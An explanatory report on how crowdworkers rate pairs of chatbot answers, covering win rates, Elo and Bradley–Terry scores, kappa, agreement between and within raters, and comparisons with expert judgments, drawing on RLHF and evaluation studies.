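# The reliability of crowdworker ratings of chatbot answers

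## How crowdworkers rate chatbot answers and how a win rate is calculated

A crowdworker does small paid tasks through an online platform. One such task is to read two chatbot answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers call each choice a preference judgment, and a collection of them preference data. AI developers use preference data to compare models, usually by reporting a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred one model's answer to another's. They also use it to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second model, the reward model, learns from the judgments to predict which answer people would prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

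Both uses mostly take the judgments at face value. But a rater can skim the answers, believe a false statement, or like a style that another rater dislikes, and a win rate of 56% doesn't show whether any of this happened.

### One rating from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a pair of answers. A user asks what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A replies with a repetitive list: increasing the money supply, then increasing the money supply and lowering the discount rate, then much the same again. Assistant B writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

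A crowdworker sees the prompt and two answers, without the names of the models. Software picks at random which answer comes first, because some raters tend to prefer whichever they read first. Random order spreads the effect of this bias evenly over both models, though it doesn't remove the bias itself. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), the researchers kept the key that linked letters to systems in a private file until the rating was over. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where the task was to pick the more persuasive of two arguments, every pair appeared in both orders.

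The instructions define what workers should count as a "better" answer, and they vary between studies. Workers in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) were told that a good reply is "sensible, engaging, and friendly", a list that leaves out accuracy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked workers to choose the more helpful and honest reply and otherwise let them follow their own intuitions. Two win rates with the same name can therefore measure different qualities.

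The worker then picks one of the two answers or, in some studies, calls a tie. In the 2023 dialogue study, each choice took 25 seconds on average and pay averaged $23 an hour, or about 16 cents per judgment. The replies in that study were only a sentence or two long. Longer answers, such as three paragraphs on monetary policy, take more time to read and even more to check.

Most studies include a few attention checks, questions with an obvious answer used to identify workers who are not reading. In the dialogue study, one question in ten was a check. If a worker missed too many, the researchers discarded all of that worker's ratings and collected new ones. *STATe-of-Thoughts* used two checks per survey, each pairing a strong argument with a deliberately spoiled one, and paid an extra dollar for passing both, which 292 of the 310 participants did.

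The last step is to combine the workers' votes. In the dialogue study, five workers judged each pair of replies, and the majority decided. If no option got three votes, the researchers recorded a tie. Readers therefore can't tell from the final table alone whether a tie means that five people saw no difference between the replies, or that two liked one, one liked the other and two abstained.

### Where the raters come from

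Task platforms supplied most of the early raters. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 (The Decoder, *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*). Amazon closed it on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), so much of the published evidence on crowdworkers describes a workforce that has since dispersed. Prolific is still running. Its employees Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people there in the US and UK to compare 28 models (*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, 2026). Participants chose their own topic, sent at least three messages to two models at once, and then judged "Model A" against "Model B". At the recommended rate of £9 an hour and a typical 15 minutes per task, this works out at about £2.25 a comparison.

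Developers also hire contractors through data firms such as Scale AI or freelance sites such as Upwork. A developer can screen contractors with a test, write them long instructions and answer their questions as they work. Bai and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, used both Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They found it easier to get careful conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. When the team first looked at who was doing the work, only about 20 people accounted for about 80% of it.

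Public voting sites don't pay their visitors. The main site is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two anonymous answers, votes, and only then learns the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe free access to the models as the incentive. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. These voters have an advantage over paid workers because they asked the question and so presumably care about the answer, but they may not be able to spot a wrong one.

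### Why developers turned to crowds

The case for using crowdworkers is older than chatbots. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave five language tasks to Mechanical Turk workers, ten per item, and compared the results with experts' labels. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for anger, fear, joy and other emotions, producing 7,000 labels at a cost of two dollars. The correlation between a single worker's scores and the experts' averaged 0.43, compared with 0.58 between one expert and the others. Averaging several workers' scores improved the correlation considerably, and on average four workers matched one expert. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but even ten were too few for fear.

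Pooling ratings reduces random error because individual workers' mistakes differ and cancel out. It doesn't remove systematic bias, such as most workers favouring longer answers. Snow and colleagues could tell the two apart because they had an expert label for every item. They also used a sample of those labels to estimate each worker's accuracy and gave better workers more weight in the vote, which raised accuracy by about four percentage points on a task of judging whether one sentence followed from another. A chatbot's travel plan or poem has no answer key, so the 2008 result only partly applies.

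RLHF gave developers a reason to collect tens of thousands of human labels. Bai and colleagues argued that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into a rule, and judging which reply is more helpful fits that description well. Their first dataset contained 44,000 choices of the more helpful reply and 42,000 choices of the more harmful one, the latter from workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. The team checked the quality of workers' writing rather than the quality of their choices, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter filtering.

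### Choosing between answers and scoring them

In pairwise rating, a rater chooses between two answers, while in absolute rating, the rater scores each answer separately, say from 1 to 7. Scores are hard to combine across raters because one person may give a 5 to an answer that another would give a 7. Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because they saw no way to hold many thousands of strangers to one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

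A pairwise vote doesn't measure how good either answer was, so a model can win every comparison with bad answers if its opponents' answers are worse. Chatbot Arena added a "both are bad" button next to "tie", which helps a little. The number of possible pairings also grows quickly as models are added, and the 28 models in the Prolific study make 378. Petrova and colleagues used an algorithm to pick the pairings whose outcome was least certain, rather than sampling them all evenly.

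### The win rate

The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

Win rate of A = (wins for A + ½ × ties) ÷ all comparisons

The 2023 dialogue study compared a chatbot with a modified version designed to choose replies that would draw longer answers from users. Over 200 pairs, the modified version won 86, lost 62 and tied 52. Each tie counts as half a win, so its win rate is (86 + 26) ÷ 200, or 56%.

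*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* instead leaves ties out of the win rate and reports them separately. Applied to the dialogue figures, that method would give 86 ÷ 148, or 58%. Anthropic's training data had no ties because Bai and colleagues kept only choices that workers had marked as stronger than the weakest available preference.

Leaving ties out moves a win rate further from 50%, unless the two models are level, and the shift is large when there are many ties. Participants in the Prolific study chose a tie in 10% of cases when asked for an overall winner, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety. Suppose that, of 100 such comparisons, one model won 20, lost 15 and tied 65. Its win rate is 52.5% if each tie counts as half a win and 57% if ties are left out, so readers can't compare win rates without knowing how ties were counted.

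### Elo and Bradley–Terry scores

A win rate also depends on the opponent. To rank many models on one scale, researchers give each model a score such that the gap between two scores predicts the win rate between them:

Expected win rate of A against B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is A's score minus B's. A gap of zero gives A an expected win rate of 50%, a gap of 100 gives 64% and a gap of 400 gives 91%. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reported the first Arena ranking, based on 4,700 votes. Vicuna-13B led with 1169 points and Koala-13B came second with 1082. The gap is 87 points, so Vicuna-13B's expected win rate against Koala-13B is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.2175)), or about 62%. Voters would be expected to prefer Koala-13B's answer in about 38 comparisons out of 100. A ten-point lead, which can decide who is first, gives an expected win rate of 51.4%. Adding 500 points to every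 model's score would leave these win rates unchanged, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

That first ranking used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An Elo system updates both competitors' scores after each contest, with larger changes for more surprising results, so the order in which votes arrive affects the final scores. This suits chess, where players improve and decline and recent games should count for more, but a fixed version of a chatbot does not change between votes. Chiang and colleagues later switched to Bradley–Terry scores, which are fitted to all the votes at once, because they are better for statistical estimation.

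Statisticians often write the Bradley–Terry formula with the constant e in place of 10 and without the 400. One unit on that scale equals about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues used the same factor to convert between Elo scores and their reward model's scores, because the gap between two reward model scores also predicts how often people will prefer one answer to the other. Leaderboards and reward models are fitted to the same kind of data in much the same way, so flaws in the judgments can affect both.

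The formula also makes the strong assumption that one score per model fits every rater. If younger raters prefer one model and older raters another, a single score averages over the difference.

### Agreement and kappa

The simplest check on raters is to give two of them the same pairs and count how often they choose alike. This percentage is hard to read on its own, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

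Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they agree perfectly. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs, and each chooses model A half the time and model B half the time. By chance, both would choose A on 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5) and both would choose B on another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.40.

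Now suppose model A is much stronger, so that each rater prefers it 90% of the time, and the raters agree on 85% of pairs. Chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Agreement is 15 points higher than in the previous example, but kappa is less than half as large.

The drop reflects real disagreement between the raters rather than a quirk of the formula. Over 200 pairs, each of these raters chose B 20 times, but they chose it for the same pair only 5 times. They agree that A is usually better but mostly disagree about when B is better. That may be good enough for someone who only wants to know which model is stronger, but it is a poor sign for training a reward model, which has to learn which answer is better for each prompt.

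Other measures cover more cases or treat chance differently. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales such as 1 to 7. Gwet's AC1 uses an estimate of chance agreement that doesn't rise when choices are lopsided. It gives 0.40 in the even case, the same as kappa, and about 0.82 in the lopsided case, where kappa gives 0.17. Both 0.17 and 0.82 are correct summaries of the same 200 pairs, so a coefficient means little without the raw agreement and the split of choices.

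Even raw agreement can mislead. In *DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026), three computer scientists compared machine-written replies to peer reviews, with a reported agreement of 70% and a Fleiss's kappa of 0.598. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4o's more often, in 78% of cases, but with a lower Cohen's kappa of 0.560. This is probably because the 70% counts only the cases in which all three experts agreed. If so, two of the three agreed in each of the other cases, and pairs of experts agreed about 80% of the time on average. With evenly split choices, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60, close to the reported 0.598.

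### When raters agree and are wrong

Kappa and similar statistics measure reliability, the degree to which repeating the rating would give the same result. Reliable ratings can still have low validity, which is the degree to which they measure the quality they are supposed to measure.

In the earlier question about bonds, Assistant B warns that mortgages may get more expensive when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. That is backwards, because buying bonds pushes their price up and interest rates down. Zheng and colleagues showed both assistants' answers to GPT-4 as an LLM judge, meaning a language model used in place of a human rater, and it described B's answer as relevant and accurate. Five crowdworkers with no training in economics might well think the same. B would still deserve to win, since A's answer had almost no content. But if B's answer were compared with a short reply that gets interest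 rates right, the same five people could all choose B's wrong answer. Agreement would be 100%, and hiring five more people like them would not correct the error.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they report that the workers still often preferred replies with broken web links, an error the workers could have found with one click.

High agreement between raters is weak evidence that their ratings are correct when they lack the relevant knowledge. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two evaluators without clinical training compared answers about health checks and reached a kappa of 0.81. A third evaluator with the same background would probably choose the same answers, but a doctor would have to judge whether those answers contain the sounder medical advice.

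Experts also make mistakes. In one task, Snow and colleagues asked workers to decide what kind of president a sentence referred to. The expert label for a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya identified him as the head of a company, and nine out of ten workers disagreed with it.

### Carelessness, mistakes and taste

A bad or unstable label can have three quite different causes, and the label looks the same whichever it was.

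Some raters click without reading either answer, or read only one. If their choices favour neither model, they add random error, which pulls the win rate towards 50% and shrinks in a majority vote as more raters are added. If they always choose the longer answer because it looks like more work, they add systematic bias. Attention checks catch the most careless raters, but these checks are easy by design, and someone who passes them may still skim a hard pair of answers.

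Other raters read everything and still get it wrong, like the imagined panel on bond purchases. Paying them more or watching them more closely would do little, because they are already trying. They need time to look things up, or knowledge they don't have. Because people tend to fall for the same plausible errors, adding raters often reproduces the mistake.

The third cause is that people want different things from a chatbot. In the Prolific study, a model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank differed by 2.8 places on average between age groups, about twice as much as between ethnic or political groups. Two raters who disagree for this reason can both be right, and each might give the same rating again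 a week later. Their disagreement lowers kappa just as carelessness does. Using more raters gives a more precise estimate of their average preference, but that average depends on whom the researchers recruited.

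## Repeat ratings: how far raters agree with each other and with themselves

Two people who judge the same pair of chatbot answers choose the same one about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the study. One person who judges the same pair twice, a few days apart, may not be much more consistent, though few studies have tested this. Repeat ratings are the cheapest check on preference data because they need no expert or answer key, but they measure reliability, not validity.

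### Agreement between two people

OpenAI gave its raters more support than most developers did. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, it hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, wrote them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A second group, hired from the same suppliers but without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

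Screening didn't lead to higher agreement. OpenAI screened mainly for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, and people who notice more may find more to disagree about. The screened and unscreened raters may also have ranked different answers, so the lower agreement among screened raters is only weak evidence that screening does any harm.

Anthropic's figure is lower, at about 63%, which Bai and colleagues called poor. It measures agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's own researchers, not among crowdworkers. The team had not selected workers based on whether they shared its idea of "helpful".

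*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a test bed in which language models stand in for human raters, selected its human raters for agreement. It gave 34 Mechanical Turk workers 25 pairs of answers for which most of the authors had agreed on the better one, and kept the 16 workers who matched those choices best. Even then, one worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time. Workers could not choose a tie, but they marked an answer as "slightly better" in about 18% of cases. The team also dropped a worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, which is a slight problem because the study went on to measure how well GPT-4 matches human raters.

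A majority of three is steadier than one person, so the 66% somewhat overstates how well individual workers agree. If the workers are interchangeable, two of them would agree on 62% of pairs if all pairs are equally hard, and on up to 66% if some pairs are obvious and workers choose at random on the rest.

The highest figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues put to six models. Their 58 raters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts rather than crowdworkers. On the first part of each question, two raters agreed 81% of the time when the researchers left out ties, and 63% when they counted them. Raters agreed fairly well about which answer was better, but poorly about whether the two answers were tied. Leaving out ties reduced the number of comparisons from 721 to 479. These figures imply that at least one rater called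 a tie in 242 comparisons, and that both did in only about 66 of these.

In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) reported agreement as Fleiss's kappa instead of a percentage. They compared their chatbot, ALMoST, with three rivals and an earlier version of itself on 80 questions. Three workers rated each comparison and were paid about 44 cents a pair. Kappa was 0.41 overall and ranged from 0.27 against the rival Vicuna to 0.61 against Dolly-v2. Since each comparison had its own three workers, the range could reflect differences between the answers or only between the workers.

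One of the authors also judged the ALMoST and Alpaca answers and reached a kappa of 0.36 with one of the workers. The three workers' kappa on the same comparison was 0.34, so the author agreed with a crowdworker about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The two 63% agreement rates mean different things. Chance would produce 50% agreement in Anthropic's data, which had two possible outcomes, but only 33% among MT-Bench raters, who could also call a tie.

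*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early experiment by Ziegler and colleagues in which raters chose among four options. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with their paid labelers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. The table below applies the kappa formula to these figures, assuming for simplicity that a random rater would pick each option equally often.

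| Comparison | Options | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, ties left out | 2 | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Ziegler's researchers with each other | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ties counted | 3 | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |
| OpenAI's screened contractors | 2 | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ziegler's researchers with labelers | 4 | 38% or 46% | 25% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
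| Bai and colleagues, researchers with crowdworkers | 2 | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

The 60% agreement with four options is a better result than OpenAI's 72.6% or Anthropic's 63%. But the corrected column isn't a fair ranking either, because some pairs of answers are much harder to judge than others.

The clearest evidence that agreement depends on the difficulty of the comparison comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which OpenAI's researchers and paid labelers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs when both summaries came from the same model, and on about 80% when one was written by a person and the other by a weaker model. The people and the task were the same, so the 15-point difference came from the choice of pairs.

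MT-Bench compared GPT-4 with LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training, so in many of its pairs one answer was clearly better. Anthropic's workers often chose between two answers from the same model. That difference could explain much of the gap between 81% and 63% agreement, even if the raters themselves did not differ. OpenAI's rankings probably contain many easy pairs too, since the best and worst of nine answers tend to differ widely in quality. A developer comparing two good models today can expect lower agreement than MT-Bench's, even from equally careful raters.

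### The same person twice

If two raters disagree, either of them might have chosen differently on another day. The only way to find out is to ask again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it knows about them, included a small test of whether raters agree with themselves. Participants from Prolific supplied questions they had once asked ChatGPT, then read two new answers to each, one written with access to notes on their lives and one without. They compared the answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75 pairs (68%).

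Conditions favored consistency because the raters had asked the questions themselves, so they didn't have to guess what the user wanted, and a language model had picked out pairs with substantial differences. If a rater has a usual choice for each pair and makes it 80% of the time, two sittings will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Some of the 24 mismatches may be smaller changes than a switch from one answer to the other, because a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counts as a mismatch.

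The same side won again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) where the first preference was slight, and in 34 of 46 (73.9%) where it was strong. A difference in this direction is expected, but the sample is too small to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +37 percentage points, even before accounting for all the judgments coming from ten people.

The researchers still acted on it, and tested their models only on the "much better" judgments, 291 of the 673. Anthropic had also dropped its workers' weakest preferences. This gives cleaner data, but it removes the close calls, which matter most when two models are nearly equal.

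*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement between raters, cites a 2025 study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people labelling text gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four tasks. *AlpacaFarm* had earlier reversed a quarter of its simulated raters' choices at random to imitate human inconsistency.

When an MT-Bench rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's reasoning. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some had presumably missed something, and some may just have deferred to a confident explanation.

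Self-agreement limits agreement between raters, so people who repeat their own choices 68% of the time can't be expected to match another person's more often than that on the same pairs. OpenAI's figure of 72.6% agreement between different people is higher only because it was measured on different pairs.

### Choosing between answers or scoring each one

Developers mostly collect pairwise choices, partly because they believe people find it easier to choose consistently than to score consistently. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. Two students judged each pair in both formats at different times, once by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by viewing both answers and choosing A, B or neither.

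To compare the formats, Dsouza and Kovatchev converted the scores into choices, treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one and equal scores as no preference. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs when choosing directly and on 54% when scoring. Weighted kappa, which treats a choice of "neither" as a smaller disagreement than opposite choices, was 0.40 for choosing and 0.38 for scoring. If only opposite choices count as disagreement, agreement was 81% for choosing and 86% for scoring. They found no evidence that pairwise data was of higher quality.

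The researchers also compared each student's verdicts across the two formats, scores and choices, which matched in only 60% of cases. A student's verdict changed between formats about as often as two students' verdicts differed. The lists of items with the widest disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter.

Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two formats may measure different things. They may be right, but the design can't show it, because no student repeated a task in the same format. If people reverse or soften a large share of their choices after three days with no change of format, that inconsistency would largely explain why the match across formats was only 60%. If a disagreement between two people on one occasion is partly luck, we would also expect the small overlap in hard cases.

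### Unstable ratings, steadier averages

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable a single score is. They took 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and had 124 Prolific workers rate them from 1 to 5 on 18 qualities, including accuracy, usefulness and rapport. After they removed seven careless submissions, each conversation had about five ratings.

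The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from real differences between conversations, rather than from strict or generous raters and random variation. For a single rating, the share was 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. For the average of about five ratings, it rose to 0.69 and 0.41. A standard formula links the two:

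Reliability of an average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rating and k is the number of raters. With r at 0.30 and k at 5.14, the typical number in the study, the result is 0.69. One person's score is therefore a poor guide to a conversation's accuracy, but the average of five can roughly rank conversations by accuracy. Averages of humanness scores still have poor reliability.

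A simpler model in the same study gave a reliability of zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. Müller and colleagues attribute this to some raters being stricter than others. That explanation is doubtful because their main estimate also counts differences in strictness as error and still reaches 0.30, so the zeros look more like a failure of the simpler model.

These raters scored conversations between people instead of choosing between chatbot answers, so the exact figures don't carry over to chatbot win rates. But *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, found something similar with chatbot answers. In that study, 468 Prolific workers rated 900 answers, with about five ratings each. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was 0.320 on the alpha scale, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's model o3 reached 0.583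 with the workers' average. A model can come closer to the average than any individual does simply because it lacks individual quirks, so this result shows that o3 predicted the workers' average rating well, but not whether that average was right.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read answers that raters had disagreed about in two datasets to find out why they disagreed. In MultiPref, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences for 12,000 pairs from the differences in scores. Kappa, weighted so that near misses count as partial agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

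The researchers set aside cases in which every rater saw a tie or a slight difference. That left substantial disagreement in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater found the first answer significantly better and at least one found the second significantly better.

After developing a list of ten causes on other examples, three of the authors coded 50 disputed pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

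| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two refusals worded differently | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
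| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between raters come from individual preference rather than rater error, and that over 75% involve factors such as an answer's length or how it interprets the request. Their examples are persuasive because the answers differ in approach and neither approach is a mistake. When asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one model described itself as robust and scalable, while another displayed a command prompt for the user to type into.

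That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The authors inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters for their reasons, so they couldn't distinguish a rater who skimmed both answers and picked the longer one from a rater who values detail. They also coded only disputed pairs. Answers to the same prompt nearly always differ in length or layout, so these differences may be just as common where raters agreed. The category of errors refers to mistakes in the answers, which some raters may have missed and others noticed but forgiven, so 14% and 24% aren't estimates of how often raters went wrong.

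Raters can legitimately disagree because they weigh two qualities differently. If so, asking about each quality separately should raise agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, 69.00% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.53% when they judged only safety. Part of the disagreement therefore came from how workers balanced the two, but they still disagreed on about three pairs in ten when judging only helpfulness.

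Raters' backgrounds explain some of the remaining disagreement. Petrova and colleagues found that age groups rank the same models differently. Xu and Jurgens cite work on offensive language in which judgments of toxicity varied with raters' political and racial attitudes, and people from a community read gang-related posts differently from academics. On less charged tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, demographic traits don't consistently explain who disagrees with whom. Even for offensiveness, moral values mattered more than where people came from. Sorting raters by age and gender can therefore miss much of the variation in taste.

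Two datasets make it possible to study this with chatbots. Kirk and colleagues released PRISM in 2024, with ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries who talked to 21 models and answered a survey about themselves. Participants chose their own topics, so two people with different opinions of a model had usually asked it different things. In DICES, which Aroyo and colleagues released in 2023, raters with recorded ages, genders and ethnicities instead judged the safety of the same chatbot conversations. More than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations, which is enough to compare groups on a single conversation, but only for safety, which is more contentious than most of what people ask chatbots about.

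### Is disagreement noise or information?

The older view is that disagreement is noise. Xu and Jurgens trace it to a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that each item has one true label and that each rater has their own error rate. It estimates the labels and error rates together, and gives less weight to raters who often disagree with the consensus. Majority voting makes a cruder version of the same assumption.

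The alternative approach doesn't assume a true label. It treats each choice as depending on both the answers and the rater, and aims to predict what each person, or each kind of person, would choose. On this view, a 3–2 split reflects real differences within the audience, so a majority vote discards the preferences of the two dissenters, and giving those raters less weight makes the problem worse.

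Which view is right depends partly on what the ratings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, supplying evidence, and exercising authority of their own. If crowdworkers are meant to apply Anthropic's idea of helpfulness at scale, their disagreements with Anthropic's researchers are errors. If they represent the public, the 63% agreement is as much a measure of the researchers as of the workers. The paper classes Bai and colleagues' workers as suppliers of evidence, because the team trusted the wisdom of the crowd.

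A rater who clicks at random is no use, whatever the ratings are for. To measure how much of the disagreement is random, researchers would need several people to judge the same pairs of answers, and each of them to judge those pairs again later. Random error lowers both agreement between people and each person's agreement with their own earlier judgments, while differences in taste lower only agreement between people.

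Suppose there are no ties and two people agree 65% of the time, which is 15 points above chance. If each person agrees with their own earlier ratings 90% of the time, or 40 points above chance, then only 15/40 of the stable preference is shared, and most of the disagreement is personal. If self-agreement is 68%, the shared portion is 15/18, and most of the disagreement is random. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring both kinds of agreement, which hardly any of the studies above did. Dsouza and Kovatchev came closest, but their students changed formats between sittings, which probably made them look less consistent than they were.

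Even this design would miss errors that come from a rater's false beliefs. Someone who believes that buying bonds raises interest rates will prefer the same wrong answer next week, and the error will look like a stable taste. To detect it, researchers would have to give raters the relevant facts before the second sitting. Raters who were mistaken should then change their choice, while those who chose an answer because they like short ones should not.

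In OpenAI's summary project, researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs when working alone, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion would probably have resolved less of the disagreement if most of it had come from differences in taste. But the researchers were colleagues working towards a shared standard, and people sometimes give way in a discussion without being convinced. Crowdworkers rating travel plans or poems have no such standard.

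A proper test would cost only $4,400. Fifty people would each judge 100 pairs twice, producing 10,000 judgments at ALMoST's rate of 44 cents each.

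## Checking crowd ratings against experts and verified answers

Repeat ratings can reveal inconsistent raters but not consistently wrong ones, so researchers also need a standard from outside the crowd. They either ask specialists to judge the same answers or use pairs in which they already know the better answer, then count how often the crowd's choice matches.

The experts in the studies below include English teachers, creative writers, chatbot developers and graduate students with a search engine, so "specialist" is a loose term. Experts also disagree with each other. In MultiPref, the dataset whose disputed pairs Zhang and colleagues coded, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of answers. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes these experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1%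 of the pairs, counting a tie as a verdict.

One expert's opinion is a poor answer key, so it is fairer to compare crowd–expert agreement with agreement between experts on the same items. If two experts agree 80% of the time and a crowdworker agrees with an expert 78% of the time, the crowdworker does about as well as another expert would.

Experts may also value different things from the people who use chatbots, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreements as something to explain rather than remove from the data. Pairs of answers in which one is known to be better avoid both problems, but such pairs are rare for open-ended requests.

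### Telling machine text from human text

Before ChatGPT, researchers often tested raters by asking whether a person or a machine had written a text, a question with a known answer. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five texts each. The texts were stories, news articles or recipes, and the machine-written ones came from OpenAI's GPT-2 or its larger successor, GPT-3. Workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, no better than guessing. They still marked about half of their answers as definite.

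When the researchers coded 150 of the workers' explanations, 47% of the labels concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and 25% concerned meaning. Brief training didn't help much. The best version, in which workers practised on three examples with explanations, raised accuracy to only 55%.

A worker who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text hasn't necessarily misjudged its quality, since a machine can write a good recipe. Workers mostly looked at the surface of the text, which matters more for chatbot ratings. Clark and colleagues warned that newer models' mistakes tend to be in the content, where a quick read won't catch them.

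Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked about quality directly. Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers scored 200 stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, written from the same prompts. They used a scale from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. The average scores for relevance and coherence were:

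| Raters | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, one story at a time | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Workers, both stories together | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.83 | 3.39 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 3.82 | 2.54 | 4.38 | 3.73 |

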